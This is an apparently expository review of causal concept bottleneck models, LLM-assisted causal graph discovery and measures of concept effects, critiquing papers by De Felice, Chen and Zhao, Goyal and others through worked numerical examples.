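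The "Asia, one concept" row shows that the named concepts don't account for all of this accuracy. The stochastic model, which passes on only a yes or no for smoking, predicted breathlessness correctly 61.8% of the time. The causally reliable model had the same single concept but reached 70.8%, almost as much as with the full list. The extra information about bronchitis and lung disease must have reached the answer through the weights, which therefore act as a residual channel. De Felice and colleagues say that the outside factors carry residual information from the input, and they count this as an advantage.

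The paper also proves that the model can approximate any function of the image, whatever graph it contains. For a variable with one direct cause, the equation is

Vᵢ = θᵢⱼ(X) · Vⱼ.

The network can make θᵢⱼ(X) any function of the image, so Vᵢ can also be any function of the image, as long as Vⱼ is not zero. The same is true with several causes, because the network can set all but one of the weights to zero.

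In an experiment consistent with the proof, De Felice and colleagues reversed, added or removed arrows at random before training. Accuracy on Asia was 71.8% with 5% of the arrows altered and 70.2% with all of them altered. On Insurance it was 67.2% in both cases, and on Hailfinder it fell from 74.0% to 72.4%. They present this as robustness to a wrong graph, which is useful if the user only wants predictions. But since the model predicts about equally well with a scrambled graph, its accuracy is no evidence that the original graph was right.

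### Corrections and the coloured digits

A graph should matter more once users correct concepts. De Felice and colleagues corrected concepts level by level from the top of the graph and measured accuracy on the variables further down. Their model's accuracy improved faster than that of the other models.

Much of this advantage was in the intermediate concepts. Correcting one concept at a time improved the final answer by a similar amount across the models. The stochastic model in this comparison was also the slightly less accurate version, which uses one covariance matrix for the whole dataset. The result shows that passing corrections down a graph helps to correct the concepts below, at least when users correct causes before effects. It is weaker evidence that this would help a doctor who wants only the diagnosis.

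The coloured digits test whether the graph protects against a misleading correlation, since green goes with odd numbers in training and even ones in testing. Before any corrections, every model, including the causally reliable one, failed on the test digits because the encoders had learnt to use the colour. Correcting the colour concept made no difference in any model, probably because the encoders already recognised the colours.

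Correcting the digit helped the causally reliable model most, raising its accuracy on odd versus even to about 90%. Its graph had an arrow to "parity" from "number" but none from "colour". In the other models, both concepts fed into the answer, so the misleading colour still influenced it after the user had entered the right digit.

However, a digit determines whether it is odd or even, so an equation that used only the corrected digit could have scored 100%. One likely reason for the remaining errors is that the weights still come from the image. The graph removes the arrow from the colour concept, but the encoder still receives green pixels when it computes the vector for parity. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that these vectors may become unreliable on unfamiliar images, which may in turn affect the equations.

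### The hiring test

The same gap between a concept and the image matters for fairness. De Felice and colleagues imagine casting an actor for a role that requires a pointy nose. The manager is biased towards attractive or heavily made-up applicants, so the researchers added two labels to photographs of celebrities:

- qualified = attractive, or heavy makeup and lipstick
- should be hired = qualified and pointy nose

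Attractiveness can affect the hiring label only through "qualified". The researchers blocked this route by fixing "qualified", then measured the causal concept effect of "attractive", which is the average change in the model's output when the concept goes from absent to present. The effect was still 21.9 percentage points in a standard bottleneck with a linear task predictor and 14.8 points in the stochastic model, but 0.0 in the causally reliable model.

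As in the blocking test by Dominici and colleagues, the zero follows from the graph. But the equation for the answer is

p(hired) = σ(θ₁(X) · qualified + θ₂(X) · pointy nose),

and both weights depend on the whole photograph. Suppose that two applicants have pointy noses and that an auditor sets "qualified" to 1 for both. The network might compute weights of 2 and 1 for the attractive applicant and −2 and 1 for the other. The first then has a 95% probability of being hired and the second 27%. Switching the "attractive" concept on or off changes neither number, so the measured effect is zero, although the model strongly favours the attractive applicant.

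Training somewhat favors this behavior. The encoder sometimes gets "qualified" wrong, but attractive applicants are always qualified under the rules, so using signs of attractiveness in the weights can compensate for the encoder's mistakes. Feeding in true values during a quarter of training reduces this benefit but doesn't remove it.

The published test can't show whether this happened, because it changes only the concept, not the photograph. To find out, researchers could fix "qualified" and "pointy nose" and compare the answers for photographs of attractive and unattractive people. They could also measure how much each variable in the graph depends on its named causes. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) trains networks so that specific concepts account for their output, and measures how much of it they explain. It describes applying this method to every variable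 in a concept graph as a natural extension.

### Are the equations causal?

De Felice and colleagues claim that their model approximates the outcomes of the true equations, though not that it recovers the equations themselves. They also claim that this approximation and the graph together are enough to compute reliable interventions. This second claim is too strong, because a model can have the right graph and fit the data perfectly but still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly.

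For example, suppose the graph has one arrow, from smoking to bronchitis. As before, 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers have bronchitis, and nothing else links the two. The image clearly shows whether a person smokes, and smoking is coded as +1 for a smoker and −1 for a non-smoker. The equation gives bronchitis a probability of σ(θ) for smokers and σ(−θ) for non-smokers. No single weight θ fits both rates, so the network learns a weight of 0.41 for images of smokers and 0.85 for non-smokers.

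The model now predicts both rates correctly. But if a user takes a smoker's image and sets smoking to −1, the probability of bronchitis falls to 40% instead of 30%. If she takes a non-smoker's image and sets smoking to +1, the probability rises to 70% instead of 60%. Training never included these combinations, because no smoker's image was labelled "non-smoker". Feeding in true concept values doesn't help, since the true value always matches the image.

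The individual weights can also mislead. In an example from De Felice and colleagues, their model gave one patient in the Asia data a 99% probability of lung cancer. Bronchitis had a positive weight in the equation for breathlessness, but lung disease had a larger negative one, so the model predicted that the patient was not breathless. In the Asia network, however, lung disease makes breathlessness more likely. The prediction may have been right for this patient, but reading the negative weight as a causal effect would suggest that lung disease protects against breathlessness.

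Such equations are difficult to design and check. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), which uses a causal model of concepts to explain an existing classifier, notes that designing reasonable equations usually takes detailed knowledge of the subject, and that there is no automated way to verify whether a causal model is reliable.

### Compiling a graph into a circuit

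Chen and Zhao's causal neural probabilistic circuit has an encoder that predicts each concept from the image, and a separate circuit that holds the causal graph. For every variable in the graph, the circuit has a table of probabilities given the variable's direct causes. Chen and Zhao estimate these tables from the training labels. The tables don't depend on the image, so they are the same for every patient.

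A probabilistic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications that computes probabilities. Suppose that smoking (s) causes both bronchitis (b) and stained fingers (t). The circuit starts from the sum

f = Σ P(s) · P(b | s) · P(t | s) · λ_s · λ_b · λ_t, over all values of s, b and t.

Each λ stands for one value of a variable. It is 1 if the question allows that value and 0 if not.

With three yes-or-no variables, the sum has eight terms. With twenty, it would have more than a million. The program avoids most of this work by adding up one variable at a time:

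f = Σ P(s) · λ_s · [Σ P(b | s) · λ_b] · [Σ P(t | s) · λ_t],

where the outer sum runs over s and the inner sums over b and t. Turning each addition and multiplication into a node gives the circuit.

The same circuit can compute probabilities given evidence and probabilities under interventions. Suppose 20% of patients smoke and the rates of bronchitis are the same as above. To find the share of patients who smoke and have bronchitis, the program switches off "non-smoker" and "no bronchitis", which gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Switching "non-smoker" back on gives the share with bronchitis, 0.36. Dividing 0.12 by 0.36 shows that a patient with bronchitis has a one-in-three chance of being a smoker.

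For a do-intervention on bronchitis, the program replaces every entry in the bronchitis table with 1 and leaves only "bronchitis" switched on. The probability of smoking is then 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, the same as before the intervention. Replacing the entries has the same effect as deleting the arrow from smoking to bronchitis.

These answers are exact for the given graph and tables. The time to answer each question is proportional to the size of the circuit, which can be exponentially large for some graphs. The circuit's size depends on the order in which the program sums out the variables. Finding the best order is computationally hard, so Chen and Zhao use a rule of thumb.

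Without corrections, the model computes

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | a) · P(a₁ | X) · … · P(a_k | X), where the sum is over all combinations a of concept values.

The encoder supplies the probability of each concept, and the circuit supplies P(Y | a), the probability of the answer given all the concepts.

### Combining the circuit with the image

After a correction, the model needs a distribution over the concepts that takes account of both the intervention and this patient's image. By Bayes' rule,

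P(A | X) after do ∝ P(A) after do × P(X | A) after do.

The circuit can compute the first factor on the right. The second factor is the probability of this exact image given the concepts, after the intervention. Popular image generators, such as diffusion models, can draw samples but don't provide this probability. There are also no post-intervention images to train on. The calculation is easy only in the special case discussed earlier, where the concepts are the image's only direct causes.

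Chen and Zhao therefore multiply two distributions that they can compute, the clamped one, which uses the image, and the circuit's, which follows the graph:

combined probability ∝ (clamped probability)^(1−α) × (circuit probability)^α.

The number α sets how much weight the circuit gets, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The program then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Take the earlier patient whose photograph showed only fingers. When a user reports that the patient smokes, clamping leaves bronchitis at 0.36, while the circuit gives 0.6. At α = 0.5, the two products are

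- bronchitis: √(0.36 × 0.6) = 0.465
- no bronchitis: √(0.64 × 0.4) = 0.506

so the combined probability is 0.465 / (0.465 + 0.506), or about 0.48. At α = 0.9 it is about 0.58. The right answer is 0.6, because the fingers provide no information about bronchitis once the user knows that the patient smokes.

The combination works badly when the image itself contains evidence. In the earlier version with a chest film, the encoder gave bronchitis a probability of 0.92. When the user reports smoking, this should rise to 0.97, but the combination lowers it. The table gives the probability after the report.

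| Image | Clamping | Combined, α = 0.5 | Combined, α = 0.9 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Fingers and chest film | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

For a single uncorrected yes-or-no concept, as here, the combined probability always lies between the two estimates. Two signs of bronchitis, such as a film and a history of smoking, therefore can't reinforce each other as they should. With the film and α = 0.9, the model would give breathlessness a probability of 0.69. The correct probability is 0.88, and clamping comes closer to it, at 0.85.

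### The error bound and its assumptions

Chen and Zhao prove an upper limit on the model's average error after an intervention. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the answer and the predicted one. The limit is

error ≤ (1 − α) · E_image + α · E_graph + E_answer.

- E_image is the error of the clamped distribution over the concepts.
- E_graph is the error of the circuit's distribution over the concepts.
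- E_answer is the circuit's error in predicting the answer from the true concepts.

If the model only clamps, α is 0 and the limit is E_image + E_answer. Using the circuit lowers the limit if E_graph is smaller than E_image. In the example with only the fingers, E_image is 0.12 and E_graph is 0, so the circuit lowers the limit. With the chest film, E_image is 0.02 and E_graph is 0.38, so the circuit raises it. E_graph can be large even if the graph and tables are perfect, because the circuit gives the same distribution for every patient with the same correction. The theorem compares upper limits on the error, so a lower limit doesn't guarantee a lower error.

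The theory assumes that the concept set is complete, meaning that it contains everything in the image that helps to predict the answer. It also assumes that the developer knows the graph and that no hidden common causes link its variables. Every direct cause of the answer must be a concept, and no concept may be an effect of the answer.

This last assumption rules out some of the most common uses of concept bottleneck models, although Chen and Zhao call it natural for them. When a model identifies a bird's species from its features or diagnoses a disease from its symptoms, the concepts are effects of the answer. The method suits tasks that predict an outcome from its causes, such as predicting breathlessness from smoking and bronchitis.

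### A comparison of six models

Chen and Zhao compared their model with five others: a standard bottleneck, a concept embedding model, a stochastic model, the causally reliable model and a version of their own model that only clamps. They corrected causes before effects.

On ordinary data, the differences were small. The new model was the most accurate at adding two handwritten digits after any number of corrections, and it was slightly ahead on Asia and Sachs. The causally reliable model was slightly ahead on faces.

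The models differed much more when the researchers turned the images upside down. The encoders' accuracy on the concepts fell from over 92% to below 20% for the digits, and from over 85% to about 50% for the faces. The new model led the next best in task accuracy by 23 percentage points after one correction on the digits, and by 24 points after two corrections on the faces.

The new model also did best after corrections on images with small pixel changes designed to mislead the encoder. The researchers left the stochastic model out of this test because the method for computing these changes doesn't work on it. In a third test, each digit had its own colour in training, and the researchers reversed the colours for testing. Concept accuracy fell below 40% before corrections, and the new model again recovered best.

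A causal graph alone can't explain these leads, since the causally reliable model also passes corrections along a causal graph. But that model's weights come from the image, so turning the image upside down probably hurts it more by disrupting its equations as well as its concepts, while the circuit's tables stay the same.

The best α depends on the images. On ordinary images, 0.3 worked best in the three cases that Chen and Zhao examined. For all the altered images, they set α to 0.9 in advance. On the upside-down images, accuracy kept rising as α increased to 1, where the model ignores the encoder's predictions for every uncorrected concept. Much of the lead on those images came from ignoring an encoder that had stopped working. In practice, someone would have to notice that the images were unfamiliar before choosing a high α. Chen and Zhao suggest using a program that detects unfamiliar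 inputs to choose α for each image, but leave this to future work.

The digit data were also unusually favourable to a method that can work without the image. In 80% of the pairs, the second digit was one more than the first, with 9 followed by 0. Once a user has corrected the first digit, a program can apply this rule and get 80% of the sums right without using the image. A model that only clamps the corrected digit must rely on its encoder for the second, and the encoders recognised fewer than one in five of the upside-down digits.

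The order of corrections helped too. If a user corrected the second digit first, the correction would be strong evidence about the first digit, which would be one lower in 80% of cases. But the circuit would still assign equal probability to all ten values of the first digit. A model that treated the correction as evidence could again get 80% of the sums right without using the image. Chen and Zhao say they don't know whether correcting causes first is the best order for their model, and they didn't test this alternative.

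The face task has little to do with causes. Chen and Zhao took five yes-or-no attributes, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", and defined each of the 32 possible combinations as a class, so a prediction is right only if all five attributes are right. The result shows that correcting two attributes helps the model predict the other three, which requires knowing only how the attributes are correlated. The researchers drew the graph by hand, so its arrows reflect their own judgement about which facial attributes affect which.

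Asia and Sachs contain no images. Following De Felice and colleagues, the researchers trained a small network to compress the concept labels into a list of numbers, then mixed this list half and half with random noise to make the model's input. The input therefore contains no unnamed features, such as the patient's age or type of camera that could leak into a medical model's concepts. Apart from the noise, the concepts are the input's only causes, so the exact formula for an intervention applies. The same is true of the digit images. These datasets would have been good for checking the combined distribution against the exact formula, but none of the six models uses that formula.

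The accuracy tests in both papers cover corrections, but they don't check whether the model predicts the result of a real intervention. This could have been tested directly on the textbook networks and the pairs of digits, because a program generated their labels. The test would force one variable to a new value in that program, generate new cases and compare their outcomes with the model's predictions.

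## Where does the causal graph come from, and how accurate is it?

A concept model can follow a causal graph only if somebody supplies one. De Felice and colleagues automate building the graph for developers who have no expert to ask. They combine a causal discovery algorithm, which infers the graph's arrows from data, with a language model, because the algorithm alone usually can't determine every arrow's direction.

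### Why data leave some arrows open

Consider lung cancer, smoking and bronchitis, three variables from the Asia network. Lung cancer and bronchitis occur together more often than chance would predict. But among smokers alone, or non-smokers alone, the two diseases are unrelated. Three graphs fit this pattern:

- lung cancer → smoking → bronchitis
- lung cancer ← smoking ← bronchitis
- lung cancer ← smoking → bronchitis

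In all three graphs, smoking is the only link between the diseases, so they become independent once we know whether a patient smokes. The graphs can produce exactly the same frequencies. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) points out that P(X)P(Y | X) and P(Y)P(X | Y) fit observations of two variables equally well. More observations therefore can't settle which variable causes the other. That takes outside knowledge or further assumptions, for example about the shape of the random noise.

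A fourth arrangement leaves a different pattern. The Asia network also contains

tuberculosis → lung disease ← lung cancer,

where "lung disease" means having either illness. Tuberculosis and lung cancer are independent in the whole population. Among patients with lung disease, however, anyone without tuberculosis must have lung cancer. Knowing the middle variable creates a dependence here, whereas in the first three graphs it removes one. A variable with two arrows pointing into it is called a collider, and data can reveal it.

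Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. According to *Knowledge-Informed Local Causal Discovery of Optimal Adjustment Sets* (2026), all graphs in a class connect the same pairs of variables, though not always in the same direction, and have the same colliders whose causes are not directly connected. Programs draw the class as a partly directed graph, with an arrow where the direction is the same in every member and a plain line where it differs.

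Some arrows follow from others. The line between lung disease and abnormal X-rays must point towards the X-rays, since the opposite direction would create a new collider with tuberculosis, which would be inconsistent with the data. By this reasoning, perfect data would determine the direction of five of the eight arrows in the Asia network. The directions of the lines between smoking and lung cancer, smoking and bronchitis, and a trip to Asia and tuberculosis would remain undetermined.

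### Searching for the class

De Felice and colleagues use greedy equivalence search. It starts with no connections, repeatedly adds the one that most improves a score, and then removes connections for as long as that improves the score. A common score is

log P(data | graph) − (k/2) · log N,

where k is the number of probabilities the graph requires and N is the number of cases. The first part rewards fit and the second penalises complexity.

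Suppose again that 20% of patients smoke and that 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers have bronchitis. Connecting the two variables requires one more probability and improves the fit by about 0.03 per case. With 100 cases, the gain of 3.0 exceeds the penalty of 2.3, so the search adds the connection. With 50 cases, the search leaves it out because the gain of 1.5 is less than the penalty of 2.0. The score is the same whichever way the arrow points, so the search looks for a class of graphs instead of a single graph.

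### From unlabelled images to a graph

The full pipeline has four steps.

1. A language model lists concepts that are relevant to the task. A filter removes names that are too long, too similar to one another or to the answer, or absent from the training data.
2. The vision-language model CLIP compares each image with each concept name, and the program turns the matches into labels.
3. Greedy equivalence search computes a partly directed graph from the labels.
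4. For each plain line, the program retrieves relevant passages from a collection of documents and asks a language model about the causal relationship. It asks ten times and uses the most frequent answer, which either directs the line or deletes it as a spurious correlation.

De Felice and colleagues used machine-generated concepts and labels only for the X-rays of collapsed lungs. Nobody knows the true causal graph for those images, so the errors in the learned graph can't be counted. The textbook networks came with the right variables and exact labels, so their results test only the last two steps.

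### Which arrows were wrong?

The table gives the number of wrong edges, which may be missing, extra, reversed or left undirected. "Flat" is the graph of a standard concept bottleneck model.

| Network | True arrows | Flat | Search | Search, then language model | Language model with documents, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Sachs | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 | 12 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 | 226 |
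| Alarm | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 | over 24 hours |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 | over 24 hours |

The search accounts for most of the improvement on four of the five networks. The paper's second score, which helps show what the language model contributed, adds 1 for each invented arrow, 1/3 for each reversed one, 1/4 for each missing one and 1/5 for each true arrow left undirected.

For Asia, the search's three mistakes add up to 0.65, or 1/4 + 2 × 1/5, so one arrow was missing and two were undirected. The missing arrow ran from a trip to Asia to tuberculosis. Only 1% of patients in this network have made the trip, which raises their risk of tuberculosis from 1% to 5%. With 10,000 cases, adding this arrow would improve the score above by about 4.0 for the connection but worsen it by 4.6 for the extra probability. The language model then only had to direct the other two arrows, from smoking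 to lung cancer and from smoking to bronchitis.

For Sachs, a network of signals between proteins in cells, the search found all 17 connections but none of their directions. These 17 mistakes count 1/5 each, for a total of 3.4. After the language model's answers, seven mistakes remained, with a total of 1.83. Since this step can't add connections, the total fits only if the language model deleted six real connections and pointed one of the eleven it kept the wrong way. It directed the other ten correctly.

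Letting the language model delete lines from the graph helped with the coloured digits. All odd digits in the training set were green, so the search connected colour with parity, and the language model removed the connection. But it also removes real causal connections that it fails to identify as causal.

On the larger networks, the language model could change little because the program asked it only about undirected lines. It could not correct arrows that the search had missed or pointed the wrong way. For Hailfinder, the count was the same with three language models and four styles of prompt, probably because the search had left no lines undirected. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) describes another method that uses a language model only to direct undirected lines, but it assumes that the true equivalence class is already known.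 That assumption leaves out the search's errors, which the Insurance and Hailfinder results show can be large.

### Changing the parts of the pipeline

De Felice and colleagues repeated the experiment with different language models, and also without retrieved documents. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-5 made 3 mistakes on Sachs, compared with 8 for GPT-4o-mini and 8.5 for GPT-4o. On the other networks, the three models' averages differed by at most two mistakes. Without retrieved documents, GPT-4o made 12 mistakes on Sachs instead of 7, but it made 10 on Alarm either way.

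The benefit on Sachs may depend on what the documents contained. De Felice and colleagues supplied local files for this network, and the example they give is the study that first published the network. Retrieving an answer from a paper is a legitimate way to build a graph, but it doesn't show how the method would work on a question that no paper has answered.

The amount of data mattered too. With 100 cases instead of 10,000, the pipeline made 6 mistakes on Asia, 47 on Insurance and 56 on Hailfinder. The flat graph had more mistakes on all three, but a developer with 100 labelled cases would still get a car insurance graph with almost as many mistakes as the true graph has arrows.

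The researchers also trained their concept model on the true graphs and found similar task accuracy, for instance 66.4% on Insurance with both graphs. They take this as evidence that the learned graph is good. But scrambling the arrows also barely changed accuracy, so the comparison can't show that the learned graph is close to the true one.

### Recall of published networks

Textbook networks have been public for decades, so a language model may repeat them from memory. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by giving a model a network's name and variables and asking for the arrows. The F1 score was 1.00 for Asia, 0.49 for Alarm and 0.36 for Insurance. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), the small model gpt-5-nano reproduced Asia almost perfectly from the network's name alone, but little or nothing of the other networks tested.

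This makes the last column of the earlier table look odd. A language model with documents made 12 mistakes on Asia, more than the 9.3 expected from random guessing. On Insurance, the language model without documents got all 351 pairs of variables wrong. These results probably reflect the prompt or how the answers were processed, as well as the model's knowledge, so they are weak evidence that language models need a search algorithm.

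Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs that experts published after their language models' training cutoff. The table compares methods by F1 score. The PC algorithm finds connections by testing for independence, and LiNGAM assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise.

| Method | COVID-19 in the lungs (11 variables) | Alzheimer's (11) | Swedish buses (11) | COVID-19 complications (63) |
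|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| LiNGAM | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Language model alone | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PC with language model | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The same language-model method had scored 0.93 on Asia. On the three small graphs, combining it with data gave better results than using either alone, so the language model contributed useful knowledge about unfamiliar graphs. No method worked on the large graph.

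These tests used language models several generations older than those of 2026. GPT-5's better result on Sachs suggests newer models may do better, but that network dates from 2005, so GPT-5 may have seen it in training. A fair test would use current models and graphs published after those models were trained.

There is also some evidence against memorisation. *DMCD* (2026), which combines language models with statistical tests, checked whether its language model could complete sentences from the papers behind its benchmarks and identify the papers from their variables. It found no sign that the model could recall the papers. However, a model may have memorised that one variable causes another even if it can't recall the source.

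### Should a language model choose the direction?

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should not be used to decide whether an arrow exists or which way it points. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal model predicts each variable only from its direct causes. For example, if rain wets the ground and wet ground makes people walk carefully, a language model still uses "rain" to predict careful walking after reading that the ground is wet.

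This shows that predicting words isn't a method for discovering causes. The answers can still be correct, because the training text includes the results of experiments that other people ran. For example, a language model can output the correct statement that smoking causes lung cancer without having a way to discover it.

Wu and colleagues have a better objection to pipelines that let a language model choose among equivalent graphs. These pipelines rely entirely on the language model for that choice, because all the equivalent graphs fit the data equally well and the data can't correct a mistake. Wu and colleagues propose using the language model only to suggest where to search and letting a statistical score pick the graph. This keeps evidence invented by the language model out of the score, but a score that rates equivalent graphs equally still can't determine the direction of the undirected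 edges.

Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, propose a compromise in which a program queries a language model five times and keeps only unanimous answers. The program uses the required arrows only to direct connections already found in the data, and strong statistical evidence can override them. For example, if the language model's answers had both lung cancer and bronchitis causing smoking, the program could reject them because they imply a collider that is inconsistent with the data. If the answers reversed only one of the two true arrows, the resulting graph would be equivalent to the true one, so the data could not reveal the error.

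To reduce the effect of memorization, Li and Russo tested their method on random graphs assembled from CauseNet, a database of causal relations, and reported competitive accuracy. The complete graphs are new, but the individual links may have appeared in a language model's training data.

### Noisy labels and missing concepts

Outside the textbook networks, the search uses imperfect labels. Suppose half of all patients smoke, and bronchitis and stained fingers each match smoking status in 90% of cases without affecting each other. Among smokers, 90% have bronchitis whether or not their fingers are stained, so the search correctly leaves the two unconnected.

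Now suppose an image-text model labels smoking wrongly for 20% of patients. Among patients labeled "smoker", 74% have bronchitis, but among those who also have stained fingers, 88% do. Stained fingers provide extra information about who really smokes, so with enough data the search will add a false connection between fingers and bronchitis. CLIP's labels were often much worse than this in the tests by Debole and colleagues, so better search algorithms alone won't fix the graph.

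Leaving "smoking" off the concept list has a similar effect. Half of all patients have bronchitis, compared with 82% of those with stained fingers, and smoking is now a hidden confounder. Greedy equivalence search assumes there are none, so it draws a line between bronchitis and stained fingers, although neither causes the other. A language model might delete the line, as it did for the coloured digits. De Felice and colleagues suggest that future versions could use partial ancestral graphs, which can represent hidden common causes.

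Long concept lists make these problems harder. The bird dataset's 112 attributes form 6,216 pairs, and asking about each pair ten times would take more than 62,000 queries. Asking only about undirected lines avoids most of these queries, but makes the result depend on the search. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is limited by the scale that current causal discovery can handle.

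### What one reversed arrow changes

The three equivalent graphs of smoking and disease show how much the choice matters. Suppose half of all patients smoke, lung cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers, and bronchitis affects 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers. A model that passes changes from causes to effects would then give these probabilities.

| Graph | Lung cancer, after setting smoking to "no" | Bronchitis, after setting smoking to "no" | Smoking, after setting lung cancer to "yes" |
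|---|---|---|---|
| lung cancer ← smoking → bronchitis (true) | 1% | 30% | 50% |
| lung cancer → smoking → bronchitis | 5.5% | 30% | 91% |
| lung cancer ← smoking ← bronchitis | 1% | 45% | 50% |

All three models make the same predictions before anyone changes a concept. But a user of the second model would conclude that preventing smoking has no effect on lung cancer, whose overall rate is 5.5%. A user of the third would conclude the same about bronchitis. The 91% in the second row would be right only if a doctor were reporting a diagnosis of lung cancer.

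A reversed arrow can also remove a concept from De Felice and colleagues' model, which keeps only variables with a causal path to the answer. If the task is to predict lung cancer and the arrow between smoking and cancer is reversed, the finished model has no "smoking" concept to inspect or correct.

### What experiments and experts would add

Researchers could tell the three graphs apart by randomly assigning some smokers to a programme that helps them quit, then comparing how often each disease occurs. The programme would reduce both diseases under the true graph, only bronchitis under the second, and only lung cancer under the third. Biologists did something similar for the Sachs network by stimulating and inhibiting individual proteins. Li and Russo note that data from such experiments are costly and often unavailable, and a dataset of labelled photographs normally contains none.

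Experts are the usual alternative. When Srivastava and colleagues gave their combined method a list of arrows that experts had ruled out for the Swedish buses, its score rose from 0.67 to 0.70. But the five experts who helped to draw the Alzheimer's graph produced substantially different individual graphs, and the final graph contains every arrow that at least two of them supported. A method's score on that graph therefore measures its agreement with the panel, which may be wrong about the disease.

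One expert answer can determine the direction of several arrows. If the data leave the chain A – B – C – D undirected and an expert says that A causes B, then B must cause C and C must cause D, because reversing either arrow would create a collider. *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* (2026) cites a 1995 theorem by Christopher Meek that four rules of this kind find every arrow that follows from the equivalence class and the expert's knowledge, provided that the two are consistent.

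The same rules also spread mistakes. If the true chain runs from D to A, one wrong answer from an expert or a language model about A and B reverses all three arrows, and the resulting graph still fits the data perfectly. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) therefore recommends treating language models' answers as uncertain, recording the source of each one, and testing how the graph changes if some are wrong.

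## How is a concept's effect on the model's output measured?

A causal graph shows which concepts can affect a model's output, but not how large each effect is. To measure an effect, researchers change a concept, hold other things fixed and record how the output changes. The result depends on whether they change the input photograph or the model's concept layer, and on what they hold fixed.

### The causal concept effect

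*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognises bicycles. Cars and bicycles often appear in the same street photographs, so the average score for "bicycle" is higher in pictures that contain a car. But if somebody edits out the cars and the scores stay the same, the cars had no effect on them.

They define the causal concept effect of a yes-or-no concept C on a classifier f as

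E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where I is the image. The do-operator acts on the process that produces the image, for example by adding a car to the scene while leaving every other concept alone. Without the do-operator, the formula is

E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0],

which is the difference in average output between images that happen to contain the concept and images that don't.

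Goyal and colleagues compared the two formulas on pictures of a single bar. The classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. A program drew the bars, so the researchers could repaint each one and measure the true effect. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. The classifier learnt to ignore colour, so the causal concept effect was zero, but the difference in average output was 0.21.

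This difference comes from the dataset. With equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones. A perfect classifier that does not use colour therefore predicts "horizontal" for 60% of red bars and 40% of green ones, which gives a difference of 0.20.

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Difference in average output | TCAV | Generated pairs | Redrawn test images |
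|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

TCAV, an older explanation method, finds the direction in a network's internal representation that separates images with a concept from images without it. It then computes the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises the score for a class. This share was high for colour even when the classifier ignored colour.

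The last two columns show estimates for cases where the original images can't be repainted. Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator that takes the class and the concept as inputs. They used it either to generate pairs of new images that differed only in colour or to redraw each test image in the other colour. The generated pairs gave estimates within 0.05 of the true effect, while the redrawn images underestimated any nonzero effect by about half or more.

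The method is harder to trust on real photographs. The generator learns from the same kind of data as the classifier, so it may add a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Changing the class should have a large effect on the output, and changing a meaningless dummy concept should have almost none. A generator that fails either check is probably unreliable, but passing both doesn't prove it changes only the intended concept.

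### Changing the photograph or the concept layer

In a concept bottleneck model, a researcher can also overwrite the concept's value directly, without generating any images. This measures something different. Suppose a model computes a score for "crow" as

0.6 × "black wing" + 0.3 × "black beak".

As in the earlier example, the "black wing" unit mostly responds to the beak. For a photograph of a crow, "black wing" and "black beak" both have a value of 1. Editing the wings to white lowers "black wing" only to 0.9. Editing the beak to white instead lowers "black beak" to 0 and "black wing" to 0.1.

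| Feature removed | Change in score after overwriting the concept | Change in score after editing the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Black wing | −0.60 | −0.06 |
| Black beak | −0.30 | −0.84 |

Overwriting the concepts suggests that the wings matter twice as much as the beak, but editing the photograph shows that the model hardly responds to the wings. Both measurements are correct, because overwriting a concept measures how the task predictor uses the number with that name, while editing the photograph measures how the whole model responds to the feature itself.

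The two can also disagree in the other direction. In the hiring test, for example, overwriting "attractive" had no effect, but editing the photograph might have had one.

Neither measurement shows what would happen in the world, where painting a crow's beak white would not change its species.

### Reviews that people rewrote

Text is easier than photographs to edit by hand. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. Each rewrite made that aspect positive, negative or absent from the review. Five people then checked each edit, and five gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars. The finished dataset has 15,089 texts.

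In the researchers' toy example, a diner's four-star review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. Making the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two stars, and making the waiter friendly raises it to five.

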